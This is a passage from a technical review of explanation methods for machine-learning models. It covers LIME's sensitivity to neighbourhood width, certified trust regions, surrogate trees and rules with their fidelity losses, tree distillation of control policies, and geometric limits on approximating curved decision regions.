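| RbX: 1.69x + y < 1.30 | 0% | 12.3% | 79.3% | 0.114 | 0.193 |

The zeros for wrongly included points result from this particular border, and the methods don't guarantee them. The anchor's edges are also a poor guide to where the model changes its answer. Any rise in y takes the applicant out of the stricter rule, although the model would still refuse the applicant until y had risen by 0.233.

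Escape distances can mislead too. On a real credit dataset, Lemhadri and colleagues used RbX to explain why a small decision tree rated one person a bad risk. The escape distances were 2.5 points for an external risk score and 0.58 months for the time since the last credit inquiry. In the tree, however, neither change is enough without the other, and no change to any single feature would alter the rating. The polytope shows that both features matter, which a search that changes one feature at a time would miss, but a person who took either distance alone as advice would still be rated a bad risk.

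In their simulations with ten features, RbX found every relevant feature for 1,000 test points in three of four scenarios. It detected relevant features better than LIME and SHAP (a method that divides a prediction among the features) in all four. The simulations didn't measure how much of the close region the polytopes cover.

### How the width decides the answer

LIME's two half-planes in the table use the same applicant, model and formula, and differ only in σ. As the neighbourhood widens, the weighted averages m_x and m_y move from 0.3 and 0.6 towards ½, the centre of the square. In a very narrow neighbourhood, x counts twice as much as y. At σ = 0.5 it counts 1.4 times as much, and with unlimited width the two features count equally. The half-plane from the widest neighbourhood agrees with the model on more of the square (90.3% against 86.7%), but it understates the change in y that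 this applicant needs by more than half.

Changing the width can reverse the sign of a weight. *OptiLIME* (2020) illustrates the effect of width with the curve x · sin x + 10. If the variations are spread evenly along the x-axis, LIME's slope at x = 1.5 is 0.92 for σ = 0.5 and −0.33 for σ = 2. Each line is the best fit for its neighbourhood, but a user would conclude from the first that raising x raises the output, and from the second that it lowers the output.

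A very small width can also fail. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest that classifies wines. With a width of σ = 0.1, LIME gave every feature a weight of zero. Raising σ from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. For the two wines they examined in detail, the linear fit accounted for at most 60% of the variance in the forest's output.

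The zeros arise because LIME draws its variations without regard to the width σ, then uses σ to weight them. The wine data have 13 features. If a variation differs from the original by a standard normal amount in each, its average weight at σ = 0.1 is (1 + 2/σ²)^(−13/2), or about 10⁻¹⁵. The original has a weight of 1, so the regression effectively has a single data point. Gaudel and colleagues instead draw the variations at the scale of σ and weight them equally. For a smooth model, the result approaches the gradient as σ shrinks. For a random forest, whose output is constant within small boxes, it still approaches zero, which is the correct local slope but is not useful as an explanation.

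There is no agreed way to choose the width. *BayLIME* (2020) states that there is no effective way to find the best one. *OptiLIME* looks for a width that balances fit and stability. *GLIME* (2023), which also builds the width into the sampling, finds that the fit peaks at a radius that depends on σ, and concludes that the sampling should match the radius the user wants explained. *Green LIME* (2025) still treats the width as a setting to choose separately for each input, and calls the usual method of rerunning LIME with different widths inefficient. With RbX, the user instead specifies a range of outputs, which a bank can state more easily than a distance in feature space.

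### Deeper networks, worse local fits

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) tested how the local fit changes as the explained network gets deeper in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. They trained networks with increasing numbers of hidden layers and explained them with LIME, using either a linear function or a small decision tree as the surrogate. They measured the surrogate's R² against the network's output on variations of the input. With three or more hidden layers, the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2. The tree did better at first, but its R² levelled off or dropped after two to three layers.

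They propose a third surrogate, a neural decision tree. To build it, they start with an ordinary tree, replace each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition, and adjust all the splits together to match the network. The table gives the average R² for a network with four hidden layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 neurons. The last column is for the linear surrogate with the sampling from *GLIME*.

| Dataset | Linear | Tree | Neural tree | Linear, *GLIME* sampling |
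|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos overstate their results when they conclude that linear models are fundamentally unable to approximate the borders of deep networks. All eight linear scores are at least 0.2, even though the networks have four hidden layers, and on the last two datasets the linear surrogate beats the ordinary tree by a wide margin. Changing only the sampling raises the linear score on every dataset and puts it ahead of the ordinary tree on six of the eight. The comparison is rough if each method was scored on its own variations,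 but it suggests that part of the loss comes from how LIME samples rather than from the linear shape.

Depth also can't be the only cause of a low R², because even a deep ReLU network is linear within each piece. A low R² means that the neighbourhood extends over many pieces. A deeper network may have smaller pieces, so a neighbourhood width that suited a shallow network can be too wide for it.

The neural tree fits better but is harder to read, because its splits are gradual and every leaf contributes to every prediction, whereas an input to an ordinary tree follows a single path that forms a rule. At the sharpness used in the experiments, before any adjustment, even a feature as far from its threshold as the 0-to-1 scale allows reaches only 76% of a full "yes". On the digits, the neural tree's explanations also varied more between runs than the linear surrogate's, with a similarity of 0.82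 compared with 0.98.

### How far an explanation reaches

A weak fit would do less harm if users knew where to stop relying on it. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, take an existing explanation e and look for the largest cube around the input in which it stays close to the model f. A cube with half-width w contains every input whose features all lie within w of the original. The task is to find

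$$\max\, w \quad \text{such that} \quad 1-|f(x)-e(x)| \ge \theta \;\text{ for every } x \text{ in the cube.}$$

They call the left-hand side of the condition "fidelity". It measures how close the two outputs are at one point, not how often the answers agree.

In the bank example, LIME's narrow explanation is off by exactly (x − 0.3)(y − 0.6), which is at most w² within a cube of half-width w. So the largest half-width is 0.5 for θ = 0.75 and 0.1 for θ = 0.99. The explanation with unlimited width is off by at most ¼ in the square, so at θ = 0.75 it holds everywhere there. At θ = 0.99 it fails even for the applicant, where it is off by 0.02. But θ = 0.75 allows an error as large as the model's cut-off. At (0.75, 0.15), inside the cube certified for θ = 0.75, the narrow explanation gives 0.315, which implies approval, but the model's score is 0.1125, a refusal.

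To find the cube with queries alone, the algorithm tests one candidate size at a time. It samples up to Q points in the part of the cube that it has not yet tested, either uniformly at random or concentrated around places where fidelity is already low. If all the points meet the threshold, it tries a larger cube, up to twice as wide; otherwise it tries a smaller one. After a fixed number of cubes, ten in the experiments, it returns the largest that passed.

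Let f* be the lowest fidelity in the cube and F(v) the share of the sampled part with a fidelity of at most v. With uniform sampling, the lowest fidelity found is within ε of f* with a probability of at least

$$1-\exp\!\big(-Q\,F(f^*+\varepsilon)\big).$$

If 0.5% of the sampled part violates the threshold, the probability that 1,000 queries miss every violation is below 0.7%. If only 0.01% does, the probability is about 90%. The bound approaches certainty as Q grows, but how large Q must be depends on F, which nobody knows in advance. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F from the sampled points, so the estimate can't reflect a corner that no sample reached.

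Their synthetic test has violations of this kind. The model has d features and is linear near the origin, and the explanation has three-quarters of the correct slope. The error is largest at two opposite corners of the cube, so the cube's true half-width is 1/d. With ten features, a cube 10% too wide violates the threshold in about two ten-billionths of its volume, so 10,000 uniform queries would almost certainly miss the violation.

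The reported half-widths are nevertheless close to the correct values. With 10,000 features and 10,000 queries per cube, the three sampling strategies gave 0.000089 to 0.000094, compared with a correct value of 0.0001. Much of this accuracy seems to come from a cautious rule for shrinking the cube. After a cube fails, the half-width of the next cubes cannot exceed the failing point's smallest coordinate above the half-width already certified. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the average or largest such coordinate instead, the results were too wide in high dimensions. The match may be partly a coincidence of the test, because the smallest of d random coordinates between 0 and 1 also averages 1/(d + 1), which is almost the correct value. Even with the cautious rule, one strategy averaged 0.117 for ten features instead of 0.1.

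The synthetic certificates took 5 to 113 seconds in that largest test, compared with 73 minutes for a general-purpose optimiser. With ten cubes and 1,000 queries per cube, a certificate uses up to 10,000 queries, twice LIME's default of 5,000 per explanation. The certificate saves queries only if the explanation can be reused for other inputs.

On a dataset of credit applicants with 23 features, Dhurandhar and colleagues reused explanations to cover every applicant with less than 20% of the queries that separate LIME explanations would have needed. They counted an applicant as covered if the applicant's values for the most important 60% of the features lay inside a certified cube, so the certificate did not formally apply to everyone. In a check, the reused explanations still met the threshold of 0.75 with high probability. New explanations computed inside a cube shared 85% of their top five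 features with the cube's certified explanation, compared with 77% for those computed outside it.

LIME's cubes were typically much larger than SHAP's, although SHAP usually matched the model exactly at the input. For one applicant, LIME fell below the threshold even at the input and so had no cube, while SHAP had a small one.

For ImageNet photographs, the cubes had half-widths of about 0.00001 for LIME and less for SHAP. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adjacent grey levels differ by about 0.004, so a cube this small contains no other ordinary digital image.

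## Trees and rules that replace the whole classifier

A shape fitted around one applicant shows little about how a bank's model treats everyone else. A *global surrogate* is a readable model of the entire classifier. To build one, a developer collects many inputs, labels each with the model's answer instead of the true one, and trains a small decision tree or rule set on these labels. An ordinary tree compares one feature with a threshold at each split, so each leaf is a box, and the tree replaces every decision region with a union of boxes.

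Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik applied this idea to neural networks in 1994 with a method that extracted rules through sampling and queries. A year later they presented TREPAN, which extracts trees. Nodes deep in a tree often receive too few training examples for choosing a good split, so TREPAN generates new inputs that reach those nodes and labels them with the network. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, count TREPAN among the early surrogates trained on a model's own labels.

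Rules can be fitted to a network without its original training data. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, evolve rule sets by repeatedly mutating and recombining them, keeping those that agree best with a network and, in one version, those with the fewest conditions. In one experiment they replaced the training data with random inputs, drawing each feature between its minimum and maximum. This reduced the rules' performance only slightly on three clinical datasets (breast cancer, heart failure and diabetes). But random inputs include combinations of values that no patient has, so agreeing with the network on them doesn't guarantee agreeing with it on real patients (see "When an inaccurate simplification still explains").

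### A staircase along a diagonal border

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant when x + y < 1, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. One sloping line describes this model exactly, but an ordinary tree can only cut parallel to the axes. The best it can do is a staircase. With four steps, the tree refuses applicants in these cases:

- x below ¼ and y below ⅞
- x from ¼ to ½ and y below ⅝
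- x from ½ to ¾ and y below ⅜
- x above ¾ and y below ⅛

With n steps, each strip is 1/n wide, and the true border drops by 1/n across it. A cut halfway down leaves two triangles, one wrongly refused and one wrongly approved. Each has two sides of length 1/(2n) and an area of 1/(8n²). The n strips contain 2n triangles, so the total disagreement is 1/(4n).

| Steps | Leaves | Disagreement with the model |
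|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 6.25% |
| 8 | 16 | 3.1% |

No other tree with the same number of leaves does better. If x changes by ℓ along the stretch of border inside a leaf, so does y, and since the leaf is a box, it contains the whole square with this stretch as its diagonal. The classifier gives each answer on half of that square, but the leaf gives only one, so it is wrong on an area of at least ℓ²/2. The values of ℓ add up to 1 over all L leaves, and the total error is lowest when they are equal, at 1/(2L).

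Halving the disagreement therefore takes twice as many leaves, and 99% fidelity takes 50. The L-shaped region needs only three leaves for a perfect match because its borders run parallel to the axes. A tree that could test x + y would match the diagonal model with a single split, but that condition would be harder to read. Researchers have also proved more general limits on the size of trees (see "How much loss is unavoidable").

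### Losses on real datasets

The 2026 studies report a wide range of losses. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) introduces AXSGC, which extracts rules from simple graph networks. These networks classify items by their own features and those of their neighbours. AXSGC takes the conditions for its rules from abductive explanations, which are sets of features that guarantee an answer. The table compares AXSGC with an earlier method, LogicXGNN, on three citation networks, using trees of the same depth.

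| Dataset | AXSGC fidelity | Rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

AXSGC was more faithful with far fewer rules, so low fidelity doesn't necessarily mean the model is too complicated for short rules. The rules may use the wrong conditions. Still, on Citeseer even the better rule set gives a different answer from the network on about one item in six.

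Other studies report the rules' accuracy, which is less informative about the model. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income, *Bern2Edge* (2026) extracted 24 to 46 rules from small networks, with accuracies of 82.9% to 84.2%. Always answering "low income" would be right about 76% of the time. The networks in *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) were over 95% accurate, and the rules extracted from the best of them were 94% accurate, which the paper treats as a sign of high fidelity. But a network and rules with those accuracies could still disagree on up to 11% of inputs.

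A small tree trained directly on the true labels cannot replace a surrogate. In the example from *ReasonX*, the ensemble had an accuracy of 0.851 and a directly trained tree of depth 3 had 0.802. That tree and the surrogate of the same depth both used capital gains, but the direct tree also used age, while the surrogate used education. A reader who used the direct tree to explain the ensemble would have named the wrong feature.

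A surrogate can also be a formula. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had GPT-6 Astra query 32 models that predict the outcomes of stroke patients, then write a formula for each. The formulas contain products of two features and "hinge" terms, which stay at zero up to a threshold and then rise linearly. Their average R² against the models' outputs was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for formulas that an analyst had fitted. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas were about three times as long, with a median of 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42.

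The formulas fit neural networks least well, with an average R² of 0.941. Their average error on these networks, 0.269 in log-odds, would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 57%. Despite the high R², an error of that size could change the classification of patients near a cut-off.

A decision tree can match the original model exactly if it is allowed to be as large as necessary. In *Towards Formal Explainability*, Schlüter (2025) converts piecewise linear neural networks into trees that compute the same function, and removes branches that no input can reach. Vidal and Ferry describe "born-again" trees, each of which exactly reproduces an entire forest. Schlüter's trees still have to represent the network's linear pieces, so they are better suited to automated checks for fairness or robustness than to human reading.

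### Predicting the loss before simplifying

Developers usually learn a surrogate's fidelity only after building it. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, calculate it in advance for one kind of simplification. Their starting point is already a formula, not a black box. It multiplies the features together, each raised to a fitted power, to score the risk of default or fraud. In logarithms the score is a weighted sum:

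$$s(x) = \sum_j \beta_j \log x_j + \text{constant}.$$

One method first removes the features with the smallest weights. On a loan dataset, this reduced 42 features to about six. The method then replaces each remaining weight with +1 or −1, which gives a *directional rule* such as "predict default when total interest is high and the last payment is low". A *scorecard* goes further and turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition worth a number of points.

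To predict the directional rule's fidelity, let d_j be the +1 or −1 that replaces the weight β_j (or 0 if the feature was removed), and let c_jk be the covariance of log x_j and log x_k in the training data. The correlation between the two scores is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}\,\beta_j d_k}{\sqrt{\big(\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}\,\beta_j \beta_k\big)\big(\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}\,d_j d_k\big)}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho .$$

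The second formula converts the correlation into Kendall's τ, which is the share of applicant pairs that have the same order under both scores, minus the share that have opposite orders. Lumadjeng and colleagues call τ "fidelity", but it measures agreement between rankings rather than answers.

Suppose the formula has weights of 1.4 for credit utilisation, −0.9 for months employed and −0.4 for age. If the log features are uncorrelated and equally spread, ρ is 0.91 and τ is 0.73, so the directional rule should rank about 86% of pairs in the same order as the full formula.

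Lumadjeng and colleagues tested the prediction by fitting five models to each of four public datasets. The table also gives the PR-AUC, which measures how well a score ranks the defaults or frauds ahead of the other cases. A random ranking would have a PR-AUC of 0.10 on Loan, 0.22 on Default, 0.002 on Creditcard and 0.09 on Fraudecom.

| Dataset | PR-AUC, full formula | Directional rule | Scorecard | Predicted τ | Observed τ |
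|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 0.886 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.578 | 0.568 |
| Default | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.731 | 0.744 |
| Creditcard | 0.677 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.614 | 0.614 |
| Fraudecom | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.759 | 0.831 |

On the first three datasets, the mean error of the prediction was 0.017 and the largest was 0.039. On Fraudecom, the mean error was 0.236. The averages in the table don't show this because errors in opposite directions cancel. For one Fraudecom model, the correlation was 0.973, which implies a τ of about 0.85, but the observed τ was 0.440. The most important features in Fraudecom are small counts, such as how many accounts share a device, so many applicants have tied scores. The conversion from ρ to τ assumes smoothly distributed features and is inaccurate when there are many ties. A developer can check for ties before relying on the prediction.

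On Default, the directional rule detects defaults as well as the full formula does but ranks applicants differently. The rule could therefore replace the formula, but it would not accurately describe how the formula ranks applicants.

Scorecards, which use yes-or-no conditions like those in a tree, lost the most on every dataset. Part of that loss occurred because Lumadjeng and colleagues usually set each threshold at the feature's median instead of optimising it, and allowed only one threshold per feature. A fitted tree would probably lose less, but the formula above can't predict how much less.

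### When the tree acts in the model's place

A *control policy* is a model that chooses an action, such as how hard to push a cart, based on the current state of a system. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, and measure it by its *return*, the total reward over one run. If a tree replaces the policy, the tree's errors affect the inputs it receives next. One different action can lead to a state that the original policy would have avoided. The tree has few training examples for that state, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

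Even a tree that agrees with the network on most steps will probably disagree with it at some point in a long run. If the tree has an independent 2.1% chance of differing from the network at each step, the first disagreement comes at about step 48 on average, and only 1.4% of 200-step runs have none.

DAgger, a standard imitation method, addresses this by repeatedly adding states that the tree reaches, along with states from the original policy, to the training data. The original policy labels each state with the action it would take (*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, 2025). VIPER, a widely used extension, also uses the policy's estimates of future reward to focus on the states where the choice of action matters most (*SPOT*, 2025).

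In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) measured the return on ten control tasks before and after replacing each network with a decision tree. They recorded each network's states and actions and fitted a tree with up to 1,024 leaves to them. The table gives the results for seven of the tasks, with the spread between runs.

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
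|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The losses in return range from nothing to more than half. The policies for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, simulated running and walking robots, lost 44% and 54%. Ringer and Tokic attribute these losses mainly to the limit on leaves. Because some policies lost nothing, the results contradict Woods and colleagues' general claim that replacing a policy with a simpler one necessarily makes it much worse.

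The tree that beat its network on LunarLander imitated a weak network. *DiPRL* (2026) reports a return of 283 for a better-trained network on the same task, but only 164 for the VIPER tree that imitated it. On DoorKey, where an agent must find a key and open a door, the return fell from 0.97 for the network to 0.55 for the tree. Results also vary between studies. VIPER's original paper reported a perfect score on an easier, 200-step version of CartPole. On the 500-step version, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) measured 457 and 480 for trees of depth 5 and 8, and cites another study that found 367.

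Ringer and Tokic also shortened their trees. Their most successful method counts how often each node is used, removes the least-used nodes and reruns the policy. It keeps the change only if the return stays above a set limit, because some rarely used nodes are crucial. For the same reason, average fidelity can hide the few disagreements that matter. The method cut the CartPole tree to six leaves without loss. On the continuous version of LunarLander, a tree with 32 leaves had a return of 206, while a tree with 126 leaves had a return of 164. The spread between runs was about 90 to 150, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

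Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured both how often decision trees agree with the networks they replace and what results the trees get. The networks steer five drones that look for three targets on a grid, and each drone's tree agreed with its network on 97.9% of held-out states. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the probability of a bad event, such as a collision, can rise by at most the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. Here that bound is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1.

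The measured differences were much smaller. The probability of a collision was 0.3% with the trees and 0.2% with the networks, and the probability of capturing all three targets was 43.8% with the trees and 48.2% with the networks. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, whereas 68% occurred when at least three others were in communication range. That may explain why the collision rate hardly changed but teamwork got worse. The comparison is inexact because Farooq and Iqbal calculated the trees' figures from a mathematical model of the drones, which adds its own approximations, and estimated the networks' figures from 10,000 simulated runs.

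These trees are too large to read, with about 1,800 leaves each at a depth of 15. Increasing the depth to 20 adds 2,400 leaves but only 0.4 points of fidelity. Much of the fidelity comes from features that Farooq and Iqbal added, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the raw observations alone, the trees agreed with the networks on only 78.2% of states. A single split on distance separates the states inside a circle around the target from those outside it, while a tree that splits on coordinates needs many boxes to approximate the same circle.

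Close agreement on recorded states doesn't ensure similar behaviour. The tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) closely matched its network on such states, but when it controlled the system, it rapidly switched the direction of the force, whereas the network had applied smooth corrections. *ORCAID* (2026), which builds rules with sloping conditions, also found that a lower imitation error did not always lead to a higher reward.

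If the aim is a readable policy that performs well, not an explanation of the existing one, imitation may be the wrong method. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) points out that a small tree can waste its few leaves on copying a complex policy. *SPOT* instead proposes optimising the tree directly for its return. Such a tree may perform better, but it doesn't explain the existing policy.

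### Trees that pass on the hard cases

A surrogate has to classify every input, including those near a border where its boxes fit badly. A *partially interpretable* model uses a simple model for some inputs and defers to the original model for the rest. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) does this with trees in which each leaf either assigns a class or defers.

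This combined system is used in place of the original model. When the tree classifies an input, its path is a complete explanation, because every input that follows that path gets the same classification. The explanation is exact for the combined system but not for the original model, which may classify some of these inputs differently.

Let R be the system's error rate and U the share of inputs it defers. Schwartz and colleagues look for trees with a low value of R + λU, where λ is the price of deferring. For a given leaf the decision is simple. The leaf defers if

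$$\text{original model's error rate in the leaf} + \lambda \;<\; \text{error rate of the leaf's best single answer}.$$

They propose three algorithms:

1. *CART-and-convert* grows a tree with CART, the standard algorithm, as if deferring were impossible. It then applies the rule above to each leaf.
2. *PI-CART* takes deferral into account when it chooses each split. It favours splits that separate easy inputs from those better left to the original model, and takes no more computation than CART.
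3. *PI-Branches* searches for the best tree as a whole, with an added penalty for each leaf. It needs features with only two values, and it ran out of memory on the two largest of 20 datasets.

They can differ on the diagonal border. Assume that the model x + y < 1 is always right. The best four-leaf tree without deferral is the two-step staircase, which errs on 12.5% of inputs. Its two large leaves have an error rate of 8.3%, and its two small ones have 25%. With λ = 0.1, CART-and-convert would keep the large leaves and defer on the small ones. The tree would then answer 75% of inputs, and the system as a whole would err on 6.25%.

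A tree designed for deferral would cut the square into four equal quarters. Two of them lie entirely on one side of the border, so the tree answers there without error. It defers on the other two, so it answers only 50% of inputs itself, but the system makes no mistakes. If the staircase tree has to defer on half of all inputs, the system still errs on 6.25%.

Schwartz and colleagues prove a limit on what the simpler method can lose in this way. For classifiers with two answers, they compare CART-and-convert with the best possible tree at the same maximum share of deferred inputs. The gap in error rate is at most

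$$R_0\,(1-2R^{*}) + \delta + \alpha \;\le\; \tfrac18(1+2\epsilon)^2 + \delta + \alpha .$$

R₀ is the error rate of the grown tree before any deferral, R\* is the lowest error rate that any allowed tree achieves, and ε is the difference between them. The term δ measures how far the choice of deferring leaves is from optimal, and α measures how unevenly the original model's errors are spread over the inputs. If ε, δ and α are all zero, the bound is R\*(1 − 2R\*), which reaches its maximum of 12.5 percentage points at R\* = ¼.

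For the four-leaf trees above, the bound is 9.4 points. The theorem allows a user to switch at random between two versions of a tree, and with such switching the staircase's actual gap at 50% deferral is 4.2 points. If the original model is much less reliable in some regions than in others, α is large and the bound is too loose to be useful.

On real data, the three algorithms performed almost equally well. The table shows their average accuracy on 15 datasets when the tree must classify at least a given share of the training inputs.

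| Share answered by the tree | CART-and-convert | PI-CART | PI-Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25% | 85.5% | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| At least 50% | 85.3% | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| At least 75% | 83.9% | 83.0% | 84.1% |

Raising the minimum share from a quarter to three-quarters lowered accuracy by about two points. The averages leave out three artificial datasets on which choosing one split at a time fails because no feature is informative by itself. PI-Branches did better on those datasets. PI-CART and PI-Branches also beat CART-and-convert on a dataset that Schwartz and colleagues built to make the original model reliable in some regions but not others.

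Another test of the method used photographs of 200 bird species. One network first predicts 112 features that a person can recognise, such as wing colour. A tree of depth 8 then either names the species from these features or defers to a second network that works directly from the pixels. The tree classified 57% of the images itself, and the whole system was as accurate as a standard design that uses a network with about 60,000 parameters for the last step. The tree's explanations start from the predicted features, so they don't cover how the first network recognised those features.

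## How much loss is unavoidable

Some of a surrogate's loss comes from the method that built it, as with the less faithful rule sets for the citation networks. The rest is unavoidable because no shape of the permitted kind matches the region exactly. Mathematicians have worked out how large this unavoidable loss can be for curved regions, decision trees and clusterings. Most of their results are for the worst case, so a particular model may lose far less.

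### A ball replaced by a box

Suppose a bank's model approves every applicant who is close enough to a typical good customer. If closeness is straight-line distance over d features, the "approve" region is a ball. A ball is convex, so it has no dents, and the whole loss from replacing it with a box inside it comes from using flat sides in place of a curved border.

Let the ball have radius 1. Opposite corners of a box inside it are at most 2 apart, so by Pythagoras the squares of the box's d side lengths add up to at most 4. For a given sum of squares, the product of the sides is largest when all the sides are equal. The largest box is therefore a cube with sides of length 2/√d, and it covers this share of the ball:

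$$\frac{(2/\sqrt{d})^{d}}{V_d}, \qquad V_2=\pi,\quad V_3=\tfrac{4}{3}\pi,\quad V_{10}=\frac{\pi^5}{120},$$

where V_d is the volume of the ball. In two dimensions the share is 2/π, or 64%. In ten dimensions the cube has a volume of 0.0102 and the ball 2.55, so the share is 0.4%. The smallest box that contains the ball has sides of length 2, and it fits just as badly.

| Features | Share of the ball covered by the largest inner box | Share of the smallest outer box that lies in the ball |
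|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.7% | 78.5% |
| 3 | 36.8% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 0.25% |

The table gives shares of volume, so if most applicants are near the centre, the inner box covers a much larger share of applicants than the table shows. The ball also has a short exact description, "distance from the typical customer below 1". The loss arises only because a box must set a separate range for each feature.

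### How many facets a curved border takes

A polytope can follow the curve more closely. A regular polygon with N corners on the unit circle has area (N/2) sin(2π/N). A square therefore omits 36% of the disc, an octagon 10.0%, and a 16-sided polygon 2.6%. Each further doubling of the number of sides cuts the loss to about a quarter.

More dimensions make this much harder, for reasons that Hoehner (2025), in *From Circles to Convex Bodies*, sets out. A smooth border curves away from a flat facet by an amount proportional to the square of the facet's width. But N facets have to share a border with d − 1 dimensions, so the width of each shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/(d−1)). Squaring that width gives

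$$\text{error} \approx C\,N^{-2/(d-1)}, \qquad N \approx \left(\frac{C}{\text{error}}\right)^{(d-1)/2}.$$

The formula holds for large N and for any convex region whose border is smooth and curved everywhere. The number C depends on the region and the dimension.

| Features | Factor by which facets must grow to halve the error | Factor to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
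| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 23 | 32,000 |
| 30 | 23,000 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

*Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* (Kur, 2017) shows that a polytope needs exponentially many facets to approximate the ball. If the number of facets grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension d, the volume on which the best polytope and the ball differ approaches the volume of the whole ball, so in the limit the polytope is no better than an empty shape. With N facets, where N is at least 10ᵈ, the best achievable error is N^(−2/(d−1)) times a factor that lies between two constants independent of d.

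Letting the replacement shape cross the region's boundary, instead of keeping it entirely inside or outside, lowers the error but doesn't change this growth rate. When a polygon with a large number of sides N replaces a disc, the constants that Hoehner lists give an error of about 6.6/N² for the best inner polygon, 3.3/N² for the best outer one and 2.5/N² for the best one that may cross the boundary. In high dimensions, the best polytope that may cross the boundary has a smaller error than the best outer polytope with the same number of facets, by a factor roughly proportional to the dimension d.

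No convex region of the same volume is harder than the ball to approximate from inside with a given number of corners, by a theorem of Macbeath that Hoehner cites. Whether the ball is also the hardest case for outer and best-fit shapes is partly open. A region with flat sides may need only a few facets, however many dimensions it has.

Counting facets can also overstate how complex a description is. *The computational complexity of convex bodies* describes a construction by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski that adds extra variables to the d features. A point belongs to the shape if some choice of the extra variables satisfies all the inequalities. This construction approximates the ball to within a factor of 1 + ε using on the order of d · ln(1/ε) inequalities, but the extra variables would mean nothing to a loan applicant.

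### When one tree depth is enough

Decision trees can describe regions that are not convex, so they need a different theory. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask how deep a tree must be to imitate a given classifier with two answers. The depth is the largest number of conditions that any input has to pass through. They first fix the kind of condition that the tree may use, such as a threshold on one feature or any half-space. They measure error as one minus the fidelity and define three properties:

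- A classifier is *approximable* if, for every distribution of inputs and every tolerance ε above zero, some finite tree has an error of at most ε.
- It is *interpretable* if, in addition, one function f(ε) limits the depth required under every distribution. For each distribution, the limit only has to hold once ε is small enough.
- It is *uniformly interpretable* if one such function works for every distribution and every ε.

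Bressan and colleagues prove that a classifier is either not approximable, approximable with no limit on the depth, or approximable at one constant depth. In the last case, the same depth is enough for 90% fidelity and for 99.999%, under every distribution. There are no intermediate cases where the depth grows slowly for some classifiers and quickly for others as ε shrinks.

The theorem requires the permitted conditions to have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points they can divide into two groups in every possible way. Half-planes have a VC dimension of three. Single-feature thresholds and half-spaces in any fixed number of dimensions meet this requirement.

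A disc can fall under any of the three outcomes, depending on the conditions and on where the inputs lie.

A tree that can use only thresholds on x cannot approximate the disc. Suppose half of the inputs are at a point inside the disc and half at a point directly above it, outside the disc. Both points have the same x, so every such tree gives them the same answer and is wrong on half of the inputs.

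A tree that may use any half-plane can approximate the disc. One way is to label many sample points and give each new input the label of the nearest one. The borders between the points' neighbourhoods are straight, so a finite tree can reproduce them. But no depth is enough for every distribution. Suppose all inputs lie in a thin ring around the circle, between radius 0.9999 and 1.0001, with as many just inside the circle as just outside it in every direction. A straight line can cut at most about 0.6% of the ring's circumference. A tree of depth 5 contains at most 31 lines, so at least 80% of the ring is uncut. In the uncut part, the tree gives the same answer on both sides of the circle and is wrong on half of the inputs, so its total error is at least 40%. A deeper tree can do better on this ring, but it fails in the same way on a thinner one.

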